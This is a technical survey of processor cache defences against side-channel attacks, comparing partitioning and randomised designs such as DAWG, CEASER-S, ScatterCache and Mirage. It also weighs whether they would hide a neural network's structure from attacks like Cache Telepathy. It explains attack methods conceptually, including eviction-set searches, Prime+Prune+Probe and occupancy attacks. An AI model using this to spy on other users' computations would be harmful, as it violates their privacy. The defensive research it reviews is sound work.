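Kiriansky and colleagues simulated an eight-core processor with a 16-way, 16-megabyte shared cache. With half the shared cache, the PARSEC programs they tested slowed down by at most 2%. With two of the 16 ways in the shared cache and two of the eight ways in the second-level cache, most slowed down by 4% to 7%, and one, a video encoder, slowed down by 12%. Programs that analyse large graphs slowed down by up to 15% with half the shared cache.

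These figures can hide abrupt slowdowns. Reserving a single way for the operating system didn't slow most programs, but it slowed PageRank, which ranks web pages by their links, by 30% on a graph of 2¹⁷ points. It made no difference on graphs half or twice that size, presumably because the smaller graph's working data fitted into 15 ways and the larger one's didn't fit even into 16.

Dividing the cache causes nearly all of DAWG's slowdown, and the extra isolation adds very little. When domains shared no data, DAWG ran at nearly the same speed as CAT. Duplicating read-only data could take up more space, so Kiriansky and colleagues compared graph programs using shared and separate copies on a real Intel processor, and found little difference for most graph sizes.

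*Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* reports a much larger performance loss. Twenty SPEC CPU2017 programs, each simulated running alone, lost about 20% of their performance on average with eight cache ways instead of 16. About half hardly slowed down, but xalancbmk lost 60%, and gcc, whose misses rose from 1.24 to 14.64 per thousand instructions, lost 53%. The comparison is harsh on partitioning because the baseline gives each program the whole cache, which seldom happens on a busy server.

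When several programs ran together, partitioning changed the average speed by between −2% and +4%. The gains came from mixes in which a memory-intensive program would otherwise have evicted other programs' data. However, the simulated partitioned cache gave each of eight domains eight ways, or 64 in total, while the undivided cache had 16, so the two caches may have differed in more than the partitioning.

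### Dividing the sets instead

A cache can support many more partitions if the system divides its sets, which page colouring does in software. Each 4-kilobyte page holds 64 lines, which map to 64 consecutive sets in a simple cache. The operating system groups pages by the sets they use, calls each group a colour, and gives different colours to different domains. The 16-megabyte cache has 16,384 sets, so there are 256 colours, and each partition keeps all 16 ways.

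A page's colour depends on its physical address, so dividing the cache by colour also divides main memory. A program that gets an eighth of the cache also gets an eighth of the memory, whether it needs more or less. Changing its share means moving its data to other pages. Page colouring also rules out the 2-megabyte pages that cloud systems use for speed, because each one covers every set in the cache. Kiriansky and colleagues noted in 2018 that Linux didn't support page colouring.

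Bespoke Cache Enclaves breaks the link with memory by changing how the hardware chooses a set. It divides the cache into clusters of 64 sets (64 kilobytes). One circuit spreads a domain's lines evenly over the clusters it owns, and a table maps each of those clusters to its actual location in the cache. The translation always takes two cycles, so its timing reveals nothing. A 32-megabyte cache can have up to 512 partitions. In a 16-core simulation by Saileshwar and colleagues, the average slowdown was 1.3% and the extra storage was below 2%.

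### Reserving space for secrets only

Encryption programs often have only a few kilobytes of sensitive data, so some designs protect that data and leave the rest of the cache shared. PLcache locks individual lines so that other programs can't evict them. StealthMem reserves cache space for sensitive memory.

*CATalyst* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2016) similarly reserves part of the cache, using CAT, a feature of existing Intel hardware. CAT supports too few partitions to give every customer one, according to a University of Adelaide summary of the work, so CATalyst uses it to create one secure region for sensitive code and data. The hypervisor, the software that runs a server's virtual machines, controls what goes into the region. The researchers built a prototype on Intel servers and reported very little slowdown.

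According to Kiriansky and colleagues, each virtual machine gets eight secure pages, or 32 kilobytes in total. That might be enough to hide the two packing routines that Cache Telepathy monitors, because their loops are short. The matrices would not fit, so an attack such as DeepCache, which records patterns across many cache sets, could still work.

### How resizing can leak

Fixed partitions waste space when programs' needs change, so many designs adjust the sizes while programs run. NoMo, short for non-monopolizable cache, limits how much of a cache set one program can occupy, but Kiriansky and colleagues say it doesn't block every leak. Even if the partitions are perfectly separate, their sizes can leak information.

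Zhao and colleagues give three examples, all involving a program that reads through a 4-megabyte array:

- The program reads the array only if a secret bit is 1. The cache then expands its partition, and the attacker's partition shrinks.
- The program always goes through the loop, but the secret determines how far apart its reads are. This changes how many cache lines it uses and therefore whether its partition grows.
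- The program always reads the whole array, but waits a millisecond first if the secret is 1. The partition always grows, and the attacker learns the secret from when it grows.

SecDCP avoids the leak by basing partition sizes only on the needs of non-sensitive programs. This works if one side is trusted and the other isn't, but two cloud customers may each have secrets to protect from the other.

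To limit the leak between such customers, a designer first has to measure it. A scheme with nine possible partition sizes reveals at most

log₂ 9 ≈ 3.2 bits

each time it chooses one. If it chooses every millisecond, that is up to 3,200 bits per second, well above the 250 bits per second that Yan calculated for SHARP. The true rate is usually lower because the nine choices aren't equally likely and most decisions leave the size unchanged.

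Untangle reduces the leak by separating the choice of partition size from the timing of the change. It uses annotations to identify memory accesses that depend on secrets, and ignores those accesses when it measures how much cache a program needs. It chooses a size after every 8 million completed instructions instead of after a fixed time, so a delay that depends on a secret can't affect the choice. The delay can still affect when the change happens, so Untangle adds a random wait and estimates how much the timing could reveal. Once a program reaches its leakage limit, its partition stays at its current size.

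In the four mixes, Untangle leaked an average of 0.4 to 1.0 bits per decision and was 11% to 14% faster than fixed partitions. An attacker who puts heavy pressure on the cache can raise the leak to 3.8 bits per decision, but the victim reaches its leakage limit sooner and loses only speed.

Untangle suits programs that handle secrets only occasionally. Zhao and colleagues tested it on workloads with ten public instructions for every one from an encryption program. If the secret is a neural network's structure, nearly all of the network's cache accesses depend on it. Annotating them all would leave Untangle with almost nothing to measure, so the network might as well have a fixed partition.

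An ordinary resizing scheme might reveal parts of a neural network's structure. At the speed of Yan and colleagues' recording, the 56×56 layer from the earlier example would take about 264 million cycles, or roughly 90 milliseconds at 3 GHz. A cache that chose a new size every millisecond would make about 90 decisions during that layer. If the next layer needed a different amount of cache, the change in size could reveal the boundary between them. Zhao and colleagues didn't test a neural network.

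### Sharing writable data

Programs in different domains sometimes need to write to the same memory, for example to pass messages through a queue. The design in *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data* allows this by dividing only the cache's tags, which record the address each line came from. Each domain has its own tags, which point to a common pool of data. If two domains use the same line, their tags point to a single copy, so a write can't leave another copy out of date.

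The pool has one place for every tag, so it never has to evict one domain's data to make room for another's. If a domain requests a line that only another domain has loaded, the cache finds it quickly but delays the response for as long as a fetch from main memory would take. In simulation, the attacker's Prime+Probe reads took 4 cycles whether or not the victim had been active. On an undivided cache, the victim's activity raised the average from 4 cycles to about 52. The design adds 2.8% to the cache's storage.

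Writes to shared lines can still leak information, but the cache can prevent this by sending every such write on to the shared level, so they all take the same time. This slowed two artificial tests that constantly wrote to shared lines, by 12% and 23%. By default, the cache applies this protection only to pages where potentially revealing events become too frequent, which permits a small leak before the protection starts.

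*Supporting Secured Integration of Microarchitectural Defenses* (2026) cites another design, VeriCache (2025), whose title describes it as a formally verified, fine-grained partitioned cache for enclaves.

### Neural networks and public clouds

The slowdowns above come from general-purpose, graph and encryption programs, so they don't show how much a neural network would slow down. The block sizes in OpenBLAS allow a rough estimate. For the 56×56 layer, the one-mebibyte packed block of A and half a mebibyte of packed columns of B would just fit into a 2-megabyte partition. With 2,048 filters instead of 256, the packed columns would need 4 mebibytes, and the program would have to fetch much of that data from main memory again for each block of A. An operator could reduce the slowdown by choosing smaller blocks.

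Cloud providers don't seem to have widely adopted strict partitioning as a defence between customers. Yan wrote in 2019 that clouds isolate customers in software while the cache hardware remains "largely unaware of security domains". The attack on Google Cloud Run, published in 2024, relied on cache conflicts between customers, which strict partitioning would have prevented. *Partitioned Tags, Shared Data*, from 2026, says the problem with writable data has prevented widespread use of partitioning on systems where domains share an operating system. This evidence is indirect, and particular services may still use partitioning.

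## Does randomising where data sits in the cache work?

Randomised caches let every program use the whole shared cache but hide which addresses compete for the same places. An attacker can still load any number of lines, but it no longer knows which of them would push out a particular victim line. The early designs only made these groups of competing lines, called eviction sets, harder to find, and researchers kept finding faster ways to search for them. Mirage, from 2021, is meant to eliminate eviction sets. No published challenge has broken that guarantee so far, but a full hardware version ran much slower than the original simulations suggested.

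### Encrypting the address

An ordinary cache takes the set number directly from a line's address, so an attacker who knows part of its own addresses can predict which ones will conflict. A cache could instead look up each line's set in a table of random numbers, but a large cache would need a very large table. Qureshi (2019), in *New Attacks and Defense for Encrypted-Address Cache*, estimates 8.5 megabytes for an 8-megabyte cache, or 1.25 megabytes if the operating system identifies the programs that need protection.

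CEASER, which Qureshi proposed in 2018, uses encryption instead of a table. In the notation of the first section, the byte at address a goes into set number

E(⌊a / B⌋) mod S,

where E stands for encryption with a secret key that the cache keeps to itself. Good encryption scrambles its input thoroughly, so lines that would have shared a set end up scattered all over the cache. The rest of the processor goes on using ordinary addresses. (Other researchers had a similar idea at about the same time. Song, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Remapped Cache Layout*, describe a design they finished in May 2018, which combines the ordinary set number with an entry from a table of random numbers.)

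Encryption alone would only delay the attacker, who could still use timing to find which lines evict one another. CEASER therefore changes the key periodically and moves the lines to their new sets a few at a time. At the recommended rate of 1%, it moves one 16-way set for every 1,600 accesses. Once it has moved every line to its new set, any eviction set the attacker found under the old key is useless.

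CEASER's security depends on whether the attacker can finish the search before the key changes. A 1-megabyte part of the cache holds 16,384 lines, so at the 1% rate a key lasts about 1.6 million accesses. The best search method at the time, from Liu and colleagues, started with a large group of lines that contained a conflict, then left out one line at a time and tested whether the rest still conflicted. This takes about L² accesses for L lines, so the attacker could search at most 1,280 lines before the key changed. Spread over 1,024 sets, those lines average 1.25 per set, while a conflict needs 17 in one set. Qureshi's original analysis concluded that an attack would take years.

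### Faster searches

Qureshi undermined this analysis a year later with two faster methods. One leaves out whole groups of lines. Suppose an attacker has 28 lines, of which three conflict in a two-way cache. The attacker divides them into seven groups of four and leaves out each group in turn. If the remaining lines still conflict, the attacker discards the four that were left out. If the three conflicting lines were in different groups, 12 lines remain after seven tests, while the older method would still have 22.

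The group method takes about 37 × L accesses for a 16-way cache, which makes it 35 times faster than the old method on a 1-megabyte cache. CEASER would have to raise its remapping rate from 1% to 35% to defend against it.

The other method exploits the replacement policy instead of searching. If 17 lines map to a 16-way set that evicts the least recently used line, reading them in rotation makes all 17 miss. The attacker notes which lines miss on the second pass, so this takes 2 × L accesses. To resist it, CEASER would have to move more than one line for every access, a remapping rate of more than 100%.

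Qureshi's answer was CEASER-S, which divides the ways into two partitions with different keys. Every program can use both partitions, so they don't isolate programs from each other. Each line now has one possible set in each partition, and the cache chooses between the two at random when it loads the line. To be sure of evicting V, the attacker has to find lines that conflict with it in both partitions. In a two-way cache with 1,024 sets, the chance that two random lines are enough falls from about one in a million to one in a trillion. Qureshi calculates that CEASER-S would withstand years of attack with the remapping rate back at 1%. It reportedly slows programs by less than 1% and adds under 100 bytes of storage.

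ScatterCache, also from 2019, extends the idea by giving each way its own mapping. *CacheFX* (2022) describes a range of designs, from CEASER with one partition to ScatterCache with one partition per way. ScatterCache's mapping also differs between security domains, according to *Evaluation of Cache Attacks on Arm Processors and Secure Caches* (2021), whereas CEASER uses the same mapping for every domain. An attacker therefore can't learn the victim's mapping just by studying how its own copy of a shared library behaves.

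### Settling for a partial eviction set

In a 16-way ScatterCache, very few lines share all 16 of V's possible places, but a line that shares just one can still evict V. V has a 1 in 16 chance of being in the shared place, and the cache has a 1 in 16 chance of putting the attacker's line there, so each such line has a 1 in 256 chance of evicting V. With about 590 of these lines, the attacker would evict V nine times out of ten.

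An attack called Prime+Prune+Probe collects these lines efficiently. The attacker loads a large group of its own lines and rereads them, dropping any that miss, until all the remaining lines are in the cache together. The attacker then waits for the victim to load V. If one of the attacker's lines is no longer in the cache, that line shares a place with V, unless another program interfered. The attacker adds it to the collection and starts again.

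*MIRAGE* (Saileshwar and Qureshi, 2021) reports that an attack of this type can find a usable partial eviction set for ScatterCache within 140,000 accesses, while the key in the 1-megabyte CEASER example lasts for 1.6 million. The attack relies on the victim loading V many times while the mapping stays the same, since each load exposes at most one of the attacker's lines. Changing the key often enough would prevent this, but every change makes the cache move its contents again.

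*Randomized Last-Level Caches Are Still Vulnerable to Cache Side-Channel Attacks* (2020) also uses experiments to demonstrate weaknesses in existing randomised caches. Its outlook for repairing them is more optimistic, and it proposes fixes for designs with one mapping and designs with several.

By then, randomised caches had been broken and repaired several times. The underlying weakness, according to *Rigorous Evaluation of Microarchitectural Side-Channels with Statistical Model Checking* (2025), is that a new line can evict only what is in the few places it is allowed to occupy, so every eviction reveals something about the new line's address. Adding more places helps but uses more power. PhantomCache, another design from this period, lets a line go into any of eight random sets of 16 ways, so the hardware has to check 128 places on every access. Saileshwar and Qureshi say this increases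 power use by 67%.

### How Mirage separates tags from data

In a fully associative cache, any line can go anywhere, so a new line can evict any other. If the cache chooses which line to evict at random, an attacker who loses a line learns that somebody loaded something, but not what. Finding a line again is difficult, because a 16-megabyte cache holds 262,144 lines and checking them all would take far longer than going to main memory.

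Mirage avoids this by placing a line's tag, the record of its address, separately from its data. The tag can go in only a few places, so the hardware can find it quickly, and it contains a pointer to the data, which can go anywhere. The tag store has 75% more entries than the cache has lines, so there are always spare tags. It is split into two halves, or skews, each with its own encryption key. Each set in each half has 14 tags, and on average eight are in use.

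When a program requests a line that isn't in the cache, Mirage does the following:

1. It encrypts the address with both keys, which gives one candidate set in each half.
2. It counts the free tags in the two sets and puts the new tag in the set with more. If they are equal, it chooses at random.
3. It picks a random line from the entire cache and evicts it. A pointer stored with the data identifies the evicted line's tag, which becomes free.
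4. It puts the new data in the vacated place and links it to the new tag.

To look up a line, the hardware checks 28 tags and follows one pointer.

The only dangerous case is when neither candidate set has a free tag. Mirage then has to evict a line from one of those sets, as an ordinary cache would, and the attacker could learn from that eviction. Saileshwar and Qureshi call this a set-associative eviction, referred to below as a set conflict.

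### Why set conflicts should be so rare

Saileshwar and Qureshi estimate how often set conflicts occur by modelling the cache as a game with balls and buckets. The buckets are the 32,768 tag sets, and the balls are the 262,144 lines. Each turn, the player picks one random bucket from each half, drops a ball into the emptier one, and removes a random ball from the whole collection. A set conflict corresponds to picking two full buckets.

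The game keeps the buckets remarkably even. A bucket with N balls can gain another only if the other bucket picked has at least N balls too. Let p(N) be the fraction of buckets that hold N balls. When N is well above the average, very few buckets hold more than N, so the chance that a turn produces a bucket with N + 1 balls is about p(N)². The chance that a turn removes a ball from a bucket with N + 1 balls is the share of all balls in such buckets, or p(N + 1) × (N + 1)/8. In the long run these two have to balance, so

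p(N + 1) ≈ 8/(N + 1) × p(N)².

About 10⁻⁹ of sets hold 13 lines and about 10⁻¹⁷ hold 14, as each additional line roughly squares the fraction. A set conflict requires two sets with 14 lines at once, which has a probability of about 10⁻³⁴ per new line. If the cache loads a line every nanosecond, a conflict occurs about once every 10¹⁷ years.

| Tags per set in each half | New lines per set conflict | Average time between conflicts |
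|---|---|---|
| 8 (no spares) | 1 | 1 nanosecond |
| 9 | 4 | 4 nanoseconds |
| 10 | 60 | 60 nanoseconds |
| 11 | 8,000 | 8 microseconds |
| 12 | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 0.16 seconds |
| 13 | 7 × 10¹⁶ | 2 years |
| 14 (standard design) | 10³⁴ | 10¹⁷ years |

Spare tags would achieve little if the cache didn't also put new data in the emptier of two sets. If it chose between the two sets at random, as CEASER-S and ScatterCache do, it would have a conflict every 2,600 misses even with 14 tags per set.

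A smaller version, Mirage-Lite, has only 12 tags per set. When both candidate sets are full, it tries to make room by moving an existing line's tag to that line's alternative set in the other half. The alternative set is also full in only about one of every 16,384 tries, so three attempts are enough to reduce conflicts to one in 22,000 years. The published range of 10⁴ to 10¹⁷ years covers these two versions.

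No experiment could confirm the larger figures directly. Saileshwar and Qureshi simulated 10 trillion turns. The results matched the formula for up to 12 tags per set, and no conflicts occurred with 13 or 14. The figure for the standard design is therefore an extrapolation, but even if it were too high by a factor of a billion, conflicts would still be 100 million years apart. They also counted a single conflict as a failure, although the best search methods they knew of needed at least a few hundred.

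Mirage is secure only if the encryption spreads addresses evenly, the two halves of the cache are independent, and the keys stay secret. An attacker who learned the keys could fill chosen sets at will. Mirage could detect this because it would cause set conflicts, which should not otherwise occur, and the cache could then change its keys and flush its contents.

The guarantee applies only to set conflicts. Mirage keeps a separate copy of shared read-only memory, such as library code, for each domain, as DAWG does. Mirage doesn't protect shared memory that programs can write to, and Saileshwar and Qureshi say that it doesn't close the occupancy channel. They also assume an inclusive shared cache. On a server chip with a non-inclusive cache, the directory would need protection as well.

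### The price in simulation

Over 58 workloads on a simulated eight-core processor, Mirage slowed programs by an average of 2%. Each access to the shared cache took four extra cycles, three for the encryption and one for the additional tags and the pointer. Misses rose by 2.4%, because random eviction sometimes removes lines that a program is about to reuse. Mcf and omnetpp slowed by 6% to 7%, while a few other programs, including sphinx, ran 5% to 19% faster. With a 64-megabyte cache, the average slowdown rose to 3.2%, because more accesses were hits and incurred the extra delay.

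The standard Mirage design needs 20% more storage and Mirage-Lite needs 17%. Most of the extra storage is for tags, which are both larger and more numerous. Each tag grows from 28 bits to 68 because it has to hold a pointer, a domain number and more of the address. Saileshwar and Qureshi estimate that the cache would take up about 22% more area and use 4 watts more power, on chips whose total power budget is 95 to 140 watts.

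### The dispute over the guarantee

Since 2023, two groups of researchers have disagreed about whether Mirage is this secure. The dispute began with a conference paper, *Are Randomized Caches Truly Random?*, which claimed to have produced set conflicts in Mirage. According to *Yet Another Mirage of Breaking MIRAGE* (Cao and Saileshwar, 2025), Saileshwar and Qureshi replied that the simulation contained a faulty version of the cipher. If so, the simulation violated the assumption that addresses spread evenly, and we can learn little about a correctly built cache from its conflicts.

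In *A short note on the paper "Are Randomized Caches Really Random?"*, Chakraborty (2023) argued that the balls-and-buckets model itself contains fallacies, and also demonstrated an occupancy attack on Mirage that used only 10% of the cache. The attack does leak information, but Mirage was not designed to prevent occupancy attacks.

*Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy* (2023, published at a major security conference in 2025) went further, claiming to recover complete AES encryption keys. The attacker fills part of the cache with its own lines, lets the victim encrypt one message, and times how long it takes to read those lines again. Repeating this with many messages is supposed to reveal the key, because the key affects which table entries the victim loads.

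Cao and Saileshwar reran the published code and found a serious mistake. The simulation restarted for each encryption and always gave Mirage's random number generator the same starting value, 42. The "random" evictions therefore followed the same sequence, and 100 repetitions of one encryption produced 100 identical timings. An attacker couldn't reset the generator like this on a real chip. When Cao and Saileshwar used a fresh starting value for each run, the timings varied by about 100,000 cycles, which hid the differences of a few thousand cycles between messages. The attack then revealed almost nothing about the key, even after thousands of encryptions.

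They also found that the analysis used about six times as many measurements as reported, and that the simulated first-level cache held 512 bytes, not the 512 kilobytes stated in the paper.

In *Addendum*, Chakraborty, Mishra and colleagues (2025) defended the original result as reproducible on the version of Mirage then available to them. They argued that using a small first-level cache only shortened the simulation, because the attack flushes that cache anyway. They then tested the corrected version by encrypting the same message with two different keys. The two sets of timings differed by far more than chance would explain (a t-statistic of 7.1), so they maintain that Mirage still leaks.

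That test is much weaker than the original claim. With enough measurements, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant, and telling two known keys apart is much easier than recovering an unknown one. Chakraborty and colleagues also rescaled the timings before comparing them, without saying whether they rescaled the two sets together. If they rescaled them separately, a single extreme value could have created a difference. They left full key recovery on the corrected version to later work.

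Cao and Saileshwar have the stronger argument in this exchange, although Saileshwar is defending his own design. Nobody has published a convincing set conflict in a correctly simulated Mirage. It is still unknown whether Mirage's occupancy leak is ever enough to reveal a key, but the answer wouldn't affect the estimate of 10¹⁷ years.

Bhatla, Bhavsar and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, looked at the separate features of randomised caches and found that no single one gives comprehensive protection. Only certain combinations work well, and others have little or no security benefit. This fits the history of Mirage, where spare tags are nearly useless unless the cache also balances the sets. (According to Cao and Saileshwar, *SoK* also repeats the disputed result about AES keys.)

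### SassCache and other successors

Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that programs shouldn't compete for the same places in the cache at all, and they recommend SassCache, which resisted their attacks best. SassCache, from 2023, builds on ScatterCache but lets each security domain use only some of the cache's places, which the hardware selects by encryption. Two domains may still share some places, but the attacker can't reach all of the victim's. This compromise between randomising and partitioning has partitioning's main drawback, which is that each program gets less space.

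*Chameleon Cache* (2022) describes a cache that behaves statistically like a fully associative one but with less overhead. The design is meant to reduce how often the cache must change its keys. Like Mirage, it leaves the occupancy channel open.

Later designs include the Maya cache (2024). Its paper's title describes it as storage-efficient and fully associative, which would address Mirage's largest overhead, its extra storage. Judging by the titles of three 2026 papers, SeqAss aims to reduce misses and slowdown, PIR-Cache uses "partial indirect replacement", and Avatar offers security on demand. The only hardware comparison so far included none of these four designs, so their overheads are harder to judge.

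### What happened when researchers built them

According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for processor researchers, the usual argument for randomised caches is that they avoid the large slowdown partitioning can cause. The evidence for this had come almost entirely from simulators. Wang, Kosak and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Caches in Hardware*, built CEASER-S, ScatterCache, SassCache and Mirage into an open-source processor with a 2-megabyte, 16-way shared cache and ran it on an FPGA, a chip with reconfigurable circuits. The processor could run complete benchmark programs averaging 290 billion instructions each, while simulations typically cover a few billion at most.

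Earlier papers had treated encryption as the main obstacle to a fast clock, and proposed spreading it over several cycles. Wang and colleagues did this, and found that other parts of the designs then limited the clock speed. The version with Mirage reached only 65% of the ordinary processor's clock speed, because the hardware had to compare many more tags and access the tag store more often. CEASER-S reached 82%, because the wiring it uses to check every incoming request against the lines it is currently moving was slow. SassCache reached 94%, and ScatterCache, the simplest of the four, reached 99%.

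Wang and colleagues then redesigned the three slower versions without changing how they place or evict lines. CEASER-S now makes other requests wait while it moves lines, and Mirage takes two more steps to read its tags. The table compares the results after these changes with those of an ordinary cache. The slowdowns include the effects of both a slower clock and fewer instructions per cycle.

| Design | Slowdown, SPEC programs | Slowdown, graph programs | Added cache area | Added cache power |
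|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScatterCache | 3.9% | 7.1% | 1.2% | 30% |
| SassCache | 6.8% | 14.3% | 1.2% | 30% |
| CEASER-S | 9.0% | 11.5% | 2.2% | 37% |
| Mirage | 13.4% | 15.5% | 14.8% | 60% |

(The power figures cover only the power that the cache uses when it is active. The area figures come from a separate estimate for a conventional chip.)

These slowdowns are several times the simulated ones, which were under 1% for CEASER-S and 2% for Mirage. Most of the loss in instructions per cycle came from the longer wait for every access, not additional misses. An ordinary cache with three cycles of artificial delay performed almost the same as ScatterCache and Mirage. SassCache was the exception. Its misses rose by 53% on the SPEC programs because each program had less cache space.

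The results may exaggerate the slowdown on a commercial chip. Most of the delay on the slowest paths came from wiring, which is relatively slow on an FPGA. A commercial processor can also run its shared cache on a separate clock, so a slower cache wouldn't necessarily slow down the cores. But commercial caches are larger and more complicated, and Wang and colleagues say the designs still need testing at that scale.

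ScatterCache has the lowest overhead of the four designs compared, but there is a published attack against it. Mirage has the strongest guarantee against set conflicts and is the slowest and largest. A designer who chose ScatterCache for its low overhead would have to change its keys often, and the table doesn't include the overhead of those changes.

There is no sign that any processor on sale uses a randomised cache. Wang and colleagues write that practical deployment "remains largely unexplored", and the earlier hardware versions of CEASER and ScatterCache they cite were also research projects on an open-source processor. A manufacturer could use a randomised cache without announcing it, but programmers would probably notice, because the standard methods for finding eviction sets would stop working. Those methods still work on recent Intel chips, and Morgan and colleagues made them faster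 in 2025.

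## Would these defences protect a neural network in practice?

Nobody seems to have tested whether these defences protect a neural network. Yan and colleagues write that PLcache, SHARP and CEASER could mitigate Cache Telepathy "with moderate performance degradation" if manufacturers built them, but they report no experiments with any of the three. A brief search of the literature found no later study that ran Cache Telepathy, or any other attack on a network's structure, against a secure cache. Designers have mostly tested their caches on encryption software, and the only other software in SHARP's tests was the PDF library Poppler.

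The prediction that PLcache, CEASER and SHARP would stop the attack now looks weaker for CEASER and SHARP. PLcache could lock the two lines of packing code that the attacker watches, so it would plausibly stop an eviction-based attack. CEASER's designer had shown in 2019, before the final version of Cache Telepathy appeared, that faster searches defeat it at the recommended remapping rate. SHARP protects only lines that stay in the victim's private caches, and a large matrix multiplication may push its own packing code out of them.

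Fayolle and colleagues count it as a flaw to claim that an attack bypasses a defence without testing it against that defence. A claim that a defence would stop an attack needs testing just as much. Results for encryption are a poor substitute for tests on neural networks, because the secret-dependent part of an encryption program may occupy a few dozen cache lines, while a neural network moves megabytes of data through the cache for every layer. This difference in data volume matters most for the occupancy channel.

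### The occupancy channel

The attacks on network structure described earlier mostly depend on which lines or sets the victim uses. In an occupancy attack, the attacker measures only how much of the cache the victim uses. The attacker fills a large part of the shared cache with its own lines, waits, and then times reading them all again. Each line the victim loads into a full cache displaces another, and some of the displaced lines belong to the attacker.

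The expected loss is easy to calculate for a cache that evicts lines at random. If the cache holds N lines, of which a belong to the attacker, and the victim loads v new ones, the attacker loses about

v × a / N

lines, as long as v is small compared with N. The formula doesn't depend on any addresses, so hiding the addresses makes no difference. This is why the channel survives in CEASER-S, ScatterCache and Mirage.

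The channel also remains open under SHARP, because an attacker who fills several megabytes of the shared cache can keep private copies of only a small fraction of those lines. SHARP prefers to evict lines without private copies, so the victim's new lines readily displace the attacker's. SecDir doesn't close the channel either, because it doesn't change how the shared cache chooses which data to evict. Strict partitioning does close it, because the victim can't displace any of the attacker's lines, however much it loads.

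*Systematic Evaluation of Randomized Cache Designs against Cache Occupancy* measured the channel with two cooperating programs and a simulated 16-megabyte cache. The receiver loaded its own lines, the sender loaded 1,000 lines to send a 0 or 2,000 to send a 1, and the receiver counted its misses. With Mirage, 10,000 receiver lines were enough to tell a 0 from a 1. The receiver missed on about 490 of them after a 0 and 540 after a 1. Most of these misses happened because the receiver's lines also evict one another at random. The ordinary cache needed about 30,000 receiver lines, and ScatterCache and CEASER-S needed about 40,000.

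The researchers conclude that Mirage is more exposed to occupancy attacks than an ordinary cache, but their test exaggerates the difference. The ordinary cache evicted none of the receiver's lines until the receiver had loaded more than 25,000, which suggests that the simulation started with an empty cache. On a working computer the cache is nearly always full, so an ordinary cache would also evict something for almost every new line.

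A second test started with a full cache. The attacker occupied 15% of it and tried 500 times to identify which SPEC CPU2017 program was running on another core. The attacker had a clear advantage with every randomised design except SassCache. Mirage again did badly, and ScatterCache did somewhat better. But the attacker got its miss counts from the simulator's statistics, which would be less noisy than timings. The same simulator produced the disputed AES result. Cao and Saileshwar, who examined only the AES attack, found a fixed random seed there, which may have made Mirage look worse in this test too.

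### What occupancy has revealed

The best-known use of the channel is to identify websites. In *Robust Website Fingerprinting Through the Cache Occupancy Channel* (2018), JavaScript running in the victim's browser records cache occupancy while the browser loads another site, and a neural network matches the recording to a known site. The attack times many cache lines together, so it doesn't need a precise clock, and it worked in mainstream browsers that had added protections against Spectre, a family of attacks on processors. It also worked when the browser loaded the page from a stored copy, a case that defeats attackers who watch network traffic.

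According to Xu and colleagues, earlier researchers also used occupancy on Apple's M1 to capture information about what was on the screen. Other occupancy attacks have detected the timing of keystrokes and the network load of neighbouring virtual machines.

The results for encryption keys are more limited. Researchers have used cache occupancy to tell two AES keys or two RSA keys apart, but the claim to have recovered a whole key from Mirage is disputed, as discussed earlier.

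The closest result for neural networks is in *MoEcho* (2025), which attacks mixture-of-experts language models. On an AMD Threadripper Pro processor running DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the attacker repeatedly filled the first-level instruction cache and timed how long this took. The time rose whenever the model ran a linear layer, so the timings showed when each of these layers began and ended. Because these timings were noisy, the attacker also monitored occupancy of the second-level cache to help estimate each expert's workload.

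An attacker could presumably count the linear layers in such a recording but not learn their dimensions. Both caches are private to a core, so the attacker has to share the victim's core. A more secure last-level cache would therefore not prevent the attack.

### Would a neural network be easier to detect than AES?

A neural network should produce a much stronger occupancy signal in the shared cache than an encryption program does. The following estimate combines latencies, block sizes and noise levels from different machines, so it is only a guide to scale.

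Suppose the attacker holds half of a 16-megabyte Mirage cache, as in the AES experiment. AES software of that kind uses four or five tables of 16 lines each, so one encryption loads at most about 80 table lines. By the formula above, the attacker loses about 40 lines. If a miss takes 122 cycles longer than a hit, as on the machine that Yan simulated for SHARP, rereading them takes about 5,000 extra cycles. Cao and Saileshwar found that Mirage's random evictions varied the attacker's timings by around 100,000 cycles, which easily hides this difference.

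By contrast, OpenBLAS reads a mebibyte of data, or 16,384 lines, for every full block of the first matrix. If these lines come from main memory, they evict about 8,000 of the attacker's lines. Reloading the evicted lines takes nearly a million extra cycles, roughly ten times the variation that hid the AES encryption.

The attacker still couldn't count packing calls this way. Rereading half the cache takes 131,072 reads, or about 6.3 million cycles at 48 cycles each, while a call to oncopy and the arithmetic after it take about 900,000. But the 56×56 layer from the earlier example would last about 264 million cycles, long enough for some 40 measurements. These might show when the layer starts and ends, and the attacker could then compare its duration with a table of known layers, as in the attack on automatically designed networks.

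Mirage would probably stop Cache Telepathy's Prime+Probe attack, because the attacker couldn't build an eviction set for the packing code. The attacker might still learn the number of large layers and how long each one takes. The failure of the AES attack is not good evidence that Mirage would also hide a neural network's structure.

### Comparing the designs

The table collects the published results for the five main designs. The slowdowns are averages unless it says otherwise.

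| Design | What it blocks | What remains | Slowdown | Extra storage | Test programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHARP | Most forced evictions from another core's private cache; flushing of read-only shared code | First use of a line; lines the victim pushes out itself; occupancy | About zero; 1.7% with newer replacement policies | Alarm counters | SPEC, PARSEC |
| SecDir | Forced evictions through the shared directory | Lines the victim pushes out itself; occupancy | About zero | 12.9% more directory storage on eight cores | SPEC, PARSEC |
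| DAWG | Evictions, hits, flushes and replacement-order leaks between domains; occupancy with fixed partitions | The victim's own response times; memory bandwidth | At most 2% for PARSEC with half the cache; mostly 4–7% with an eighth; up to 15% for graph programs with half | Two lists of ways per domain | PARSEC, graph programs |
| CEASER-S | Finding an eviction set before the key changes | Partial eviction sets; reloads of shared code; occupancy | Under 1% simulated; 9–11.5% in hardware | Under 100 bytes | SPEC, graph programs |
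| Mirage | Set conflicts; reloads of read-only shared code | Shared writable memory; occupancy | 2% simulated; 13.4–15.5% in hardware | 20% more cache storage | SPEC, graph programs |

A difference of a few percentage points between rows means very little, because the researchers used different simulators, cache sizes and versions of the test programs. For example, CEASER's original tests used an 8-megabyte cache, while SassCache's used a 1-megabyte cache.

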